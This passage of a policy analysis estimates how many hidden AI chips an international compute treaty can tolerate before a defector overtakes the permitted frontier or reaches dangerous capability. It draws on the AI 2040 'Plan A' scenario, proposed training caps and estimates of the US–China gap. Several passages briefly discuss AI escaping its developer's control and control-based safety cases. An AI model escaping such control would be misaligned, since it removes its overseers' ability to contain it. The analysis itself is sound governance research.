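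The defector may also not need to reach the treaty limit to take the lead, because the parties that keep the treaty may not have built the most capable AI it allows. If their best model were at 3 × 10^26 while the treaty allowed 5 × 10^26, about 13,000 hidden chips would give the defector the strongest AI, even though it had not yet passed the legal limit. The formula should use whichever of these two levels the other governments would feel threatened to see the defector pass.

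### The hidden project in AI 2040

The fullest published attempt to work out such a race is *AI 2040*, a long scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. It recommends an international deal called Plan A and predicts what would follow if governments adopted it, but does not predict that they will. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, companies make their AI research public, and dozens of developers catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, whereas *AI 2040* expects it in about 2030 without the deal.

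The lawful frontier keeps advancing during those years, mostly because the parties train on more and more chips. The gap F − D in the formula is small because everyone has roughly caught up by lawful means, so a defector's task is almost entirely to match P.

A supplement to the scenario estimates what share of the world's AI compute a secret Chinese project could obtain without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation, if the project began a year before the deal. The median estimate is about 0.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. This assumes that China runs the project competently and that the United States carries out the agreed policies competently. The supplement adds that an American project could probably divert a similar share, though that case was studied less closely.

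| Quantity in the scenario | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World stock at the start of 2029 | about 200 million |
| Part of that stock used for AI research and development | about 100 million |
| Median estimate of what a hidden project could obtain | 1.5 million |
| Hidden project in the scenario's Chinese branch | about 500,000 |

The figure of 1.5 million chips does not account for inspectors finding the project later. It equals 0.5 per cent of the world's stock only if the world has about 300 million chips when the deal takes effect, which is plausible given how fast the stock is growing by then. The branch in which China cheats assumes a smaller project of 500,000 chips, which is 0.25 per cent of the world's stock at the start of 2029 and 0.5 per cent of the chips then used for AI research.

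Half a million chips is a realistic amount for a country to acquire outside official channels. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total compute. The smugglers evaded American export controls, but many buyers might have no reason to hide their chips from a future treaty inspectorate. Epoch's figure is also a total for the whole country rather than for a single project. Still, the median is 26 times the 25,000 chips in the worked example, so a government that gathered even 4 per cent of the smuggled chips into a secret project could overtake a frontier frozen at 5 × 10^26 within a year.

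One of the scenario's authors puts the overall risk from hidden projects in Plan A at around 20 per cent. The figure covers the chance that a secret project overtakes the lawful parties or comes close enough to force them to act. It is his personal judgement and depends on many things besides chips, including whether either side would attempt such a project, which he thinks may be unlikely. He considers hidden projects a smaller danger than the deal breaking down, which a colleague puts at about 50 per cent over the first ten years.

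The part about forcing their hand supports a cautious reading of the relative measure. A government that discovers a rival gaining on the frontier may resume racing at once rather than wait to be overtaken, so the treaty could fail while the defector is still behind. On that view, the significant amount of compute is the number of chips that lets a defector gain on the frontier, P ÷ (f × u), and the starting gap affects only how long it takes for other governments to become alarmed.

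The estimates are tentative. In *Plan A*, a list of questions that the scenario left open, Larsen (2026) writes that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain. He thinks more work could greatly improve the analysis, and he lists the topic among those where he would most like others to contribute.

### Ten years for one year's work

Readers soon questioned the hidden project's slow progress. By one reader's account, the scenario has the deal take full effect in early 2030, about a year before unrestrained racing would have produced superintelligence. Yet the hidden project seems to need until about 2043 to build AI that matches top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, and until about 2044 to reach superintelligence. The reader asked why one year of work should take the hidden project more than ten, especially since it could use the public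 research.

An author replied that compute drives much of AI progress and that the hidden project would have only about 500,000 chips. The rest of the world would have about 200 million, half of them used for AI research. The scenario also tries to make progress depend more on extra chips than on new algorithms, since ideas can reach a secret project much more easily than hardware. The author added that the project would probably not survive until 2044. By 2040, the parties are confident that no hidden project exists, thanks to better lie detectors and methods of checking AI use that protect companies' secrets. He thought that even without these, inspectors would very likely have found a project of that size.

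The reply explains why the project is slow, but compute alone does not explain the scenario's timeline of about fourteen years. A hundred million chips working for one year deliver as much compute as 500,000 chips working for 200 years, so if progress were proportional to compute, the hidden project would finish in about 2230. The shorter timeline presumably reflects the published research that the project can use, and that a hundred million chips do not make a hundred times as much progress as one million. Developers duplicate one another's experiments, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

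The estimate is therefore sensitive to how much progress depends on the quantity of compute, and researchers have little direct evidence about that. A hidden project might overcome its 200-to-one disadvantage in a few years if extra chips bring steeply diminishing returns, but it has no hope of catching up if returns diminish only slightly.

One author said that hidden projects would worry him much more if the deal started after AI had begun to automate its own development. A defector that started from a model close to superintelligence would have little work left to do. The scenario's deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and he would prefer it to begin even earlier.

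Another reader compared the hidden chips with the human brain. By a rough estimate, a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so one H100 has the raw speed of one brain, and the median project of 1.5 million chips has that of 1.5 million brains. The reader argued that such a project could create a superintelligence with an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, whatever its share of the world's chips. An author answered that this danger was a reason to rely on growth in compute and restrain algorithms, as Plan A does, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed to avoid. Relative estimates usually rest on the assumption that the defector's methods are about as good as its rivals', so they are of little help with this question.

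### The pace to beat

To overtake the permitted frontier, a defector with 500,000 hidden chips has to outpace only the progress that the treaty allows the owners of the 200 million lawful chips to make. Plan A is designed to keep that progress slower than the lawful chips would make possible, so the ratio of chips overstates the defector's disadvantage.

The formula includes P and leaves out the size of the lawful stock. A hidden project of 500,000 chips produces about 7.9 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If the treaty lets the frontier grow by less than that, the project gains on it, and it makes no difference whether the lawful parties own two million chips or 200 million. Chips that serve customers, stand idle or run approved safety tests do not move the frontier that the defector is chasing. What counts is how much of the lawful stock the treaty allows to push the frontier forward:

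| Share of 200 million lawful chips advancing the frontier | Number of chips | Advantage over 500,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 million | 200 to 1 |
| 5% | 10 million | 20 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 1 million | 2 to 1 |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | none |

The first row corresponds to the comparison in the author's reply, in which half the world's chips work on AI research. But the lawful parties in the scenario take about ten years to make progress they could have made in one. If progress is proportional to compute, which is a crude assumption, they move as fast as 10 million chips would in a race, and their advantage over the hidden project is about 20 to one. The margin looks even narrower on the dates the reader inferred, since the hidden project would reach superintelligence only three or four years after the lawful frontier does. A project somewhat larger than expected, or somewhat better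 at using public research, could close that gap, so a 20 per cent risk is easier to understand than the ratio of chips alone would suggest.

Lawful developers may also get less out of each chip. Plan A proposes that the parties accept less efficient methods where these are safer, such as training models that reason in readable language, and make up the loss with extra compute. A hidden project would have no reason to accept that loss. If safe methods needed three times as much compute for the same capability, 500,000 hidden chips would match 1.5 million lawful ones. F and P would then have to be measured in effective compute, because a count of raw FLOP would overstate the lawful parties' lead by a factor of three.

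The number of chips that can safely go missing depends on the permitted frontier's pace, not on the world's stock, so a share of that stock is as poor a tolerance here as under the absolute measure. Suppose drafters let 0.25 per cent of a stock of 200 million chips go missing, because 500,000 chips could not keep up with the permitted frontier. Over the next few years, companies build data centres to serve customers and the world's stock grows to 800 million, while the treaty holds P where it was. The same 0.25 per cent would then allow two million missing chips, four times as many as the drafters had judged safe.

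## How does the strictness of the cap change which measure fits?

Both measures count the chips a defector needs to climb from its starting level D, and they differ only in how far it has to climb. With the relative formula rearranged to match the absolute one, they are:

Absolute: N = (C − D) ÷ (f × u × T)

Relative: N = (F + P × T − D) ÷ (f × u × T)

Subtracting the relative number from the absolute one cancels D and leaves

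(C − F − P × T) ÷ (f × u × T)

The numerator of this fraction is the safety margin left at the end of T, the gap between the permitted frontier and the dangerous level. As long as some margin remains, a defector needs fewer chips to overtake the frontier than to reach danger. The two numbers are equal when F + P × T = C, meaning the permitted frontier reaches the dangerous level at the end of T. Beyond that point, a defector can build dangerous AI while still trailing the developers who keep the treaty.

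The table uses the same illustrative defector as before, with D = 10^26, C = 10^28 and one year in which to cheat.

| Permitted frontier at the end of the year | Chips to overtake it | Chips to reach danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 25,000 | 630,000 |
| 5 × 10^27 | 310,000 | 630,000 |
| 10^28 | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| 5 × 10^28 | 3.2 million | 630,000 |

A strict cap keeps the frontier far below C, as in the top row, while a loose one lets it approach or exceed C. Loosening the cap a hundredfold multiplies the relative number by about 125 but doesn't change the absolute number.

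### Which number becomes the tolerance

A defector can build dangerous AI once its hidden stock of chips reaches the absolute number, and can take the lead once the stock reaches the relative number. If either outcome would wreck the treaty, the tolerance has to stay below the smaller of the two numbers. If the members would object only to a defector that was both ahead and dangerous, the tolerance can rise to the larger.

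In the top row, the tolerance is 25,000 chips under the either-harm rule and 630,000 under the both-harms rule. In the bottom row, it is 630,000 and 3.2 million, respectively. Under the either-harm rule, the relative measure sets the tolerance for a strict treaty and the absolute measure sets it for a loose one. Under the both-harms rule, the reverse is true.

A government that gave up a lead to join and also fears a catastrophe would want the either-harm rule. The argument for the both-harms rule is that lawful parties with AI at least as capable as a defector's may be able to patch the software the defector attacks or deter it from acting. That argument is more persuasive for cyberattacks than for engineered pathogens or an AI that escapes its developer's control, because having better AI might do little to undo either of those.

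When the cap is strict, drafters can apply the either-harm rule without agreeing on C, the amount of compute at which danger begins. With the frontier frozen at 5 × 10^26, the tolerance is 25,000 chips whether C is 10^27 or 10^29. Under the both-harms rule, the tolerance would rise from 57,000 chips to 6.3 million over the same range, and nobody has a good estimate of C. When the cap is loose, the either-harm rule also requires an estimate of C, because the absolute number is then the smaller one.

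The crossover also depends on how long a defector can stay hidden. If the frontier starts at 5 × 10^26 and grows by P = 10^27 a year, the two numbers change as follows:

| Time available | Chips to overtake the frontier | Chips to reach danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89,000 | 630,000 |
| 5 years | 68,000 | 130,000 |
| 9.5 years | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| 20 years | 65,000 | 31,000 |

As T grows, the relative number levels off near its floor of 63,000, while the absolute number keeps falling. A treaty would therefore use the relative number here if its inspectors expect to catch cheats within a year or two, and the absolute number if they might miss a project for 15 years. If the frontier is frozen, the two numbers never cross, because a longer T shrinks both by the same proportion.

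### The caps in four proposals

The proposed limits on training differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues' draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) bans runs above 10^25 FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both ban runs above 10^27 FLOP.

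| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Chips that could match the cap in a year, starting from nothing | Years until a run at the cap is worth 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 63 | 8.4 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 630 | 6.3 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 63,000 | 2.1 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 63,000 | 2.1 |

The last column assumes that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, and that nobody tightens the cap. If C is 10^28 with the algorithms of the treaty's first year, lawful developers would reach it in about two years under a cap of 10^27 and in more than eight under a cap of 10^24. The cap therefore also determines when the absolute measure replaces the relative one.

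Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise the cap quickly, on the advice of an expert panel. The panel would monitor a broad set of capability tests and lower the cap whenever a model matched an earlier one's performance with less compute. If the cap fell as fast as algorithms improved, F would stay constant in effective compute and the crossover would not happen. The 10^25 figure is less firm than the table suggests, since their paper mentions it as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, above which closer scrutiny would begin.

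The third column is a poor guide to the relative number under the two lowest caps. The illustrative defector already has a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is above both caps. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so a defector has to beat the best of those. If that model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the defector needs 25,000 chips to take the lead. It could break the rules with 63 chips, but at threefold annual gains, a new run at the cap would take more than five years to become worth as much as the best existing model. When a cap is set below what developers have already built, the permitted frontier is therefore the best model that existed when the treaty began.

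That may now be true of all four, because if growth has continued at its past rate, the largest runs of late 2026 are already above 10^27 FLOP.

A limit on computing speed can also be stricter than the limit on total FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list bans on processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second for *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and 10^20 for Aguirre's proposal, equal to 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. If these limits apply to each cluster of chips, the largest cluster under *A Narrow Path* would take more than six years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP at half speed, while the largest under Aguirre's proposal would take under eight months. Even with the same training cap, one cluster under *A Narrow Path* could raise the frontier by only 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so a defector with slightly more than 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be gaining on it.

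### Plan A and a full shutdown

Plan A, which Larsen and his co-authors recommend in *AI 2040*, has a much looser cap than any of these. According to Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing and describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together, at the same rate. They advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds, so that AIs of that level can work on making superintelligence safe.

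*AI 2040* also describes a full shutdown, Plan S. Its authors are sympathetic to this plan but do not recommend it because they think it would be unstable and hard to win support for, according to the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Alexander points to arms control, where the START treaties on nuclear arsenals held for a few decades before lapsing and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also cites the chips that inspectors fail to trace. Under the scenario's estimates, these would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage, so a much longer pause would give a hidden project time to finish.

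One reader asked why governments with the will to adopt Plan A could not instead dismantle the chip supply chain, destroying much of the existing stock, the factories, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and then watch for anyone rebuilding them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was unsure but thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. He worried about a hidden project with, say, 100,000 chips, which would confer little geostrategic advantage under Plan A but might confer a substantial one after a shutdown. He imagined a 2040 in which the economy has recovered and talks on restarting AI safely are still dragging on. In that scenario, the hidden project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research.

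In the model, 100,000 chips produce about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year. Starting from D = 10^26, they reach C = 10^28 in a little over six years, or in under eight months once the project's algorithms are ten times as efficient. Neither time depends on what the lawful parties are doing, so under the absolute measure the hidden project is as dangerous in Plan A as in a shutdown. Only the relative measure gives different results for the two cases. If a shutdown freezes the frontier at 5 × 10^26, the project leads the world after three months. In Plan A, if lawful developers move as fast as 10 million chips would in an unrestrained race, they advance a hundred times as fast as the project.

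Kokotajlo's remark therefore depends on the both-harms rule, or something close to it. It assumes that a dangerous system matters less when others have better ones. The hundred-to-one ratio would do little to reassure someone who thinks a single uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe anywhere.

In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors estimated that the hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if the cheats were highly competent. A thirtieth of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is small compared with what an unrestrained laboratory could do, but it is 17 times the largest run that Scher and colleagues would allow.

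Plan A's advantage over the hidden project shrinks during the pause. While the ceiling stays at the level of top human experts, P is close to zero, and a defector can catch up with a frontier that has stopped moving. The lawful parties would still have far more chips on which to run their models, but they may already have passed the crossover by then. *Introducing Plan A* rests the safety case for these AIs mainly on control, with guarded data centres that they could not escape even if they tried. A hidden project has no outside inspectors to enforce these precautions, so a capability that is tolerable under the treaty could exceed the dangerous level there. If so, under the either-harm rule, the absolute number would set Plan A's tolerance in the late 2030s.

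Public research helps the defector under any growing cap. One of the scenario's authors estimates that a hidden project could use about 38 per cent of all progress in capabilities if developers publish nearly all their methods, against 7 per cent if they keep their algorithms secret. If a share s of the frontier's growth reaches the defector through published research, its own chips have to supply s × P × T less under both formulas. With P = 10^27 and s = 0.38, the relative number for one year falls from 89,000 to 65,000 and the absolute number from 630,000 to about 600,000. Both fall by the same amount, so the crossover doesn't move, but the smaller number falls by a larger proportion.

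### A few hidden warheads

Theorists of nuclear disarmament met the same difficulty, because each hidden warhead matters more as the legal limit falls. Suppose two countries agree to keep 1,500 warheads each and one hides another 20. It has about 1 per cent more than its rival, which could still retaliate and destroy it. If the limit is 20 each, the cheating country has twice as many as its rival. If the limit is zero, it is the world's only nuclear power.

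The economist Thomas Schelling considered the extreme case in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962). He argued that countries would still know how to make weapons after disarming, so a crisis could set off a race to rearm. The stability of a disarmed world would depend on how much a country gained by starting that race first. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (1996), the physicist Steve Fetter surveyed ways of checking declared warheads and fissile material, and accepted that no inspection could prove that a country with a long history of production had kept nothing back.

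This argument also supports a small tolerance for chips under a strict cap, but the comparison is imperfect. A hidden warhead can destroy a city however many warheads others have, while a hidden AI trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP may lead the world and be no more harmful than last year's chatbots. AI below the dangerous level is assumed to pose no absolute danger. However, unlike a hidden warhead, hidden chips become a greater threat over time because they keep computing. If 100,000 of them produced only a modest lead in their first year, they would still reach C in their seventh.

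Schelling's point about rearmament applies more directly, because lawful chips are a reserve the other parties can use to respond to a defector. A project that ran 100,000 hidden chips for a year would have done 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Ten million lawful chips could match that in about four days on paper, though a real training run can't be compressed that much. If a shutdown had left the other parties with only 100,000 chips, they would need a year, and the defector's chips would still be running. A large lawful stock therefore makes a given amount of hidden compute less significant, even when the treaty bars most of that stock from frontier training.

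### When the lawful chips are the danger

The objection to keeping such a reserve is that lawful developers could also use it to race. Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds large structures of dry wood to study the fire.

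His concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Plan A restrains software from about 2030 but lets chips accumulate, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

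Banned algorithms would also accumulate. Companies in Plan A may study new algorithms but must publish them, and the treaty body then decides which are too dangerous to use. A defector could use all the banned algorithms at once. As more countries and companies acquired the chips, more of them could do this, and each might be tempted to defect first for fear that another would.

In the model, Plan A's lawful stock is probably about 300 million H100-equivalents when the deal takes effect. On paper, those chips could supply the worked example's 9.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 18 hours at half speed. Even if inspectors kept hidden chips below every tolerance derived here, the treaty could still end in disaster if someone seized control of chips that the inspectors had counted correctly.

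The speed-up may be smaller than these figures imply. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research needs time as well as compute. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, adding chips won't make it finish sooner. Compressing a year of research into a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay immediately, without having tested how. This weakens the 600-fold figure more than it weakens the basic objection to Plan A, because an explosion that lasted two months would still leave little time to respond.

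How much danger the reserve adds also depends on what would have happened without the treaty. Davidson grants that if an unrestrained race were 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, a faster race could hardly be worse. But if the risk were 10 per cent, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A might create a new danger.

Plan A accepts much of this. One co-author has written that the extra chips could easily make things worse than no slowdown at all if the deal collapsed without preparation. Plan A's main answer is to threaten to destroy a violator's data centres and to arrange for both sides to fall back on small agreed stocks. It also argues that a pause needs some progress to be useful, and that chips are a better source of it than algorithms, which spread more easily to secret projects.

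Davidson would start by banning the construction of more chips and factories, and allow slow progress through better software. He concedes that adding compute is probably the safer route to capability, because a larger model can reason in readable text where a smaller one might have to use internal codes that people can't follow. But governments that started with software could add chips later, while those that started with chips would have to destroy hugely valuable property to change course.

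The two routes have opposite effects on the tolerance. Suppose lawful training compute stays at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and algorithms improve threefold a year, with every improvement reaching the defector. A defector starting from nothing then always needs about 32,000 chips to match the frontier in a year, because each improvement helps both sides equally. The number it needs to reach a dangerous level of capability falls from 630,000 to 32,000 in about 2.7 years. If algorithms stand still and the frontier grows through compute, the number needed to reach danger stays at 630,000, and the number needed to match the frontier rises towards it. Plan A takes this second route, which makes it easier for inspectors to find hidden chips but leaves the parties facing a worse collapse if the deal fails.

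Davidson suggests ways to limit the leaks, such as favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, or designing lawful software to run badly on the kinds of chip a secret project would have. If these worked, the software route would reduce the tolerance more slowly. Larsen would like others to write several scenarios, including a version of Plan A that relies mainly on limiting compute. He thinks this version might be easier to enforce.

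### Does a lead over harmless AI matter?

The case for the relative measure under a strict cap depends on whether overtaking matters when both sides are far from danger. With the frontier frozen at 5 × 10^26, a defector with 25,000 chips takes the lead after a year. At the same rate, and with unchanged algorithms, it reaches 10^28 after 25 years. In the meantime, it has a somewhat better model than anyone else, but relatively few chips to run it on. Countries tolerate larger advantages for their rivals in many civilian technologies. If this kind of lead doesn't matter, a treaty that treated 25,000 missing chips as an emergency would damage its credibility over a small advantage.

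One argument for the relative measure is that nobody knows where danger begins. The permitted frontier is the highest level at which people have used AI widely without a catastrophe. A defector that passes it would be the first to find out what happens above that level, in secret and without outside testing. If the danger threshold might be anywhere above the frontier, the relative measure also gives the best available estimate of the smallest stock that could be dangerous, so even a government that cares only about catastrophe has reason to use it. This argument is weaker when the cap is very low. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the rules of Scher and colleagues' draft, but developers had trained dozens of models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A defector that made such a run with 2025's methods would therefore be working at a scale developers already knew.

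A defector's lead can also carry over if the cap collapses. Suppose the defector runs 100,000 chips for a year and reaches 1.7 × 10^27, the other parties find out, and everyone goes back to increasing training compute 4.5-fold each year. The defector then reaches 10^28 in 14 months and the others in 24. If AI at that level can speed up its own development, a ten-month lead might decide the contest.

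Whether the lead lasts that long depends on how far away danger is and how many chips the other parties have in reserve. If C were 10^29, the defector would take about 2.7 years to reach it, and a country with more chips could probably make up the ten months in that time. A low cap therefore makes an early lead less threatening, as long as the countries that kept the treaty still have enough chips to catch up. A shutdown that destroyed those chips would remove this advantage, because the defector's 100,000 chips might then be the largest working stock in the world.

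Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks a shutdown has a chance. He expects people who use AI to work out how to control superintelligence to settle on wrong answers, so anyone who built it with something like today's methods would fail, whether in a secret laboratory or a licensed one. On this view, a lead doesn't help whoever has it, and only whether anyone reaches C matters. But a government that disagreed would still want the lead and might hide chips to get it. The absolute measure would then correspond to the harm Soares fears, while the smaller relative number would mark the point at which other governments, seeing a rival ahead, began to abandon the shutdown.

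## How do gaps in capability change the answer?

The permitted frontier splits a defector's climb to danger into two parts:

C − D = (F − D) + (C − F)

A defector only has to close the starting gap, F − D, to overtake a frozen frontier, but it also has to cross the safety margin, C − F, to build dangerous AI.

In the running example (D = 10^26, F = 5 × 10^26, C = 10^28), the starting gap is 4 × 10^26 and the safety margin is 9.5 × 10^27. Closing the starting gap is therefore the whole task under the relative measure and 4 per cent of the task under the absolute one. The table covers different starting and dangerous levels, with the frontier frozen and one year to cheat.

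| Defector's starting level D | Chips to overtake the frontier | Chips to reach C = 10^28 | Chips to reach C = 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 630,000 | 63,000 |
| 10^26 | 25,000 | 630,000 | 57,000 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 13,000 | 620,000 | 44,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | any | 600,000 | 32,000 |

A defector that starts level with the frontier overtakes it with even one hidden chip, but still needs about 600,000 chips to reach the dangerous level of 10^28. Lowering that level to 10^27 doesn't change how many chips a defector needs to catch up with the frontier, but it cuts the number that a defector at 10^26 needs to reach the dangerous level from 630,000 to 57,000. It also makes the starting gap matter more to the absolute measure, because the gap between 10^26 and the frontier is now 44 per cent of the distance from 10^26 to 10^27. A defector that starts at the frontier therefore needs little more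 than half as many chips to reach the dangerous level as one that starts at 10^26.

The bottom row describes whichever country leads when the treaty begins, since its best model is the permitted frontier. Under a strict relative measure, inspectors could let 25,000 chips go missing in the follower's territory and none in the leader's. No inspectorate could enforce a tolerance of zero, and a leader would be unlikely to sign a treaty that held it to a harsher standard than its rival. Drafters could avoid this by counting only a meaningful lead. If that means twice the frontier, the leader would need about 32,000 hidden chips and the follower 57,000. Drafters could also let the frontier grow, since the floor of 63,000 chips at P = 10^27 a year applies to the leader too.

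The wording of a freeze can also determine whether the starting gap lasts. If the treaty holds each company at its present level, the followers stay behind, but if it lets them catch up with the leader by lawful means, every party eventually reaches F and the relative number falls to zero for everyone.

### Estimates of the gap in late 2026

Analysts usually state the gap between American and Chinese AI in months, but the formula uses effective compute, so the months have to be converted. Earlier sections used growth of about 4.5 times a year in the size of the largest training runs and a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, which together multiply effective compute by about 13.5 a year. At that pace, the example's fivefold starting gap equals a little over seven months.

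*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the United States currently leads China by about seven months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, by the US government's centre for testing AI, put that Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

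The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which covers models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. It counts each model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

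| Estimate | Gap | Implied D if F = 5 × 10^26 | Chips to overtake in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 2.6 × 10^26 | 15,000 |
| Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's figure | 4 months | 2.1 × 10^26 | 18,000 |
| Finke | 7 months | 1.1 × 10^26 | 25,000 |
| NIST, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 0.9 × 10^26 | 26,000 |

The estimates of the lag differ by a factor of almost three, but the resulting chip counts differ by a factor of less than two. Even a defector with no model would need only 32,000 chips, so a longer lag soon stops making much difference. The absolute measure stays between 620,000 and 630,000 chips in every row. Drafters who use the relative measure need to know whether a rival is level or three months behind, but whether it is eight or twelve months behind matters much less.

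The measured gap between models can depend more on the choice of test than on the date. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an article on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the latest index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and ranks twelfth, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. The same Kimi model ranked fourth until Artificial Analysis revised its tests in October to include more realistic software engineering and scientific work.

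The gap is wider still in hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the British and American government institutes, including one in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government that mainly fears cyberattacks would therefore assign China a much lower D than one that looks at general ability.

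All these figures compare publicly available models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A treaty would have to count unreleased models too, because a defector starts from the best model it has.

### Closing a gap without chips

Stealing the leading model's weights is the quickest way to close the gap, because it moves a defector from D to F at once without a hidden training run. In the example, this saves the defector 25,000 chips, which is the entire relative number and 4 per cent of the absolute one. If the dangerous level were 10^27, the same theft would save 44 per cent of the chips the defector needs to reach danger.

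Distillation is slower but requires no break-in. A developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collects Anthropic's allegations of this. Anthropic alleges that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributes more than 28.8 million of those exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Another of the four, MiniMax, reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

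One company made these counts of its competitors' conduct, and even accurate counts would not show how much the answers helped. On one index of general capability, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that such data cannot be used to separate what Chinese engineers achieved themselves from what they copied.

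How a defector keeps up matters to a treaty, because copying stops helping once it has caught up. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. They consider a slowdown among American companies without a deal with China, but the division applies equally to a defector chasing a frontier frozen at F. If the defector has stayed three months behind by imitation, it will probably reach F and stall there, because it will have nothing better to imitate. To go further, it needs its own methods and its own hidden chips. A short lag is therefore good evidence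 that a defector can catch up, but weaker evidence that it can take the lead.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar argument in support of American policy. It puts US models "at least several months ahead" and attributes China's closeness to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible by 2028 if the US closed the loopholes and stopped the distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. For a treaty, such a lead would add little to the relative number, because a defector 24 months behind would still need only about 32,000 chips to overtake a frozen frontier in a year.

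Published research is the third route, and the one a treaty can most directly open or close. The analysis that produced the earlier leakage estimates of 38 and 7 per cent, by a Plan A co-author, also considers an intermediate secrecy regime. It assumes that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from more training compute, and that a hidden project can share in the compute half only by stealing the finished weights. Its table labels the algorithm figures as the share that developers defend, but the totals are correct only if those figures are the share that leaks.

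| Regime | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Share of all progress leaked | Chips to overtake in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish their training code and algorithms | 67% | 10% | 38% | 44,000 |
| Isolated auditors see the code and pass on agreed safety findings | 47% | 1% | 24% | 53,000 |
| Isolated auditors pass on almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 64,000 |

The last column uses this model's figures, with D = 10^26, F = 5 × 10^26 and P = 10^27 a year. With no leaks, the defector would need 68,000 chips. The calculation treats a leak as extra effective compute for the defector. Leaked algorithms would also make every hidden chip more productive, so the true numbers are probably lower.

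The same author estimates that governments and the public would receive 90 per cent of the information relevant to safety decisions under full publication, 40 per cent under the filtered regime and none under the strictest one. Plan A allows the larger leak in return for open scrutiny.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

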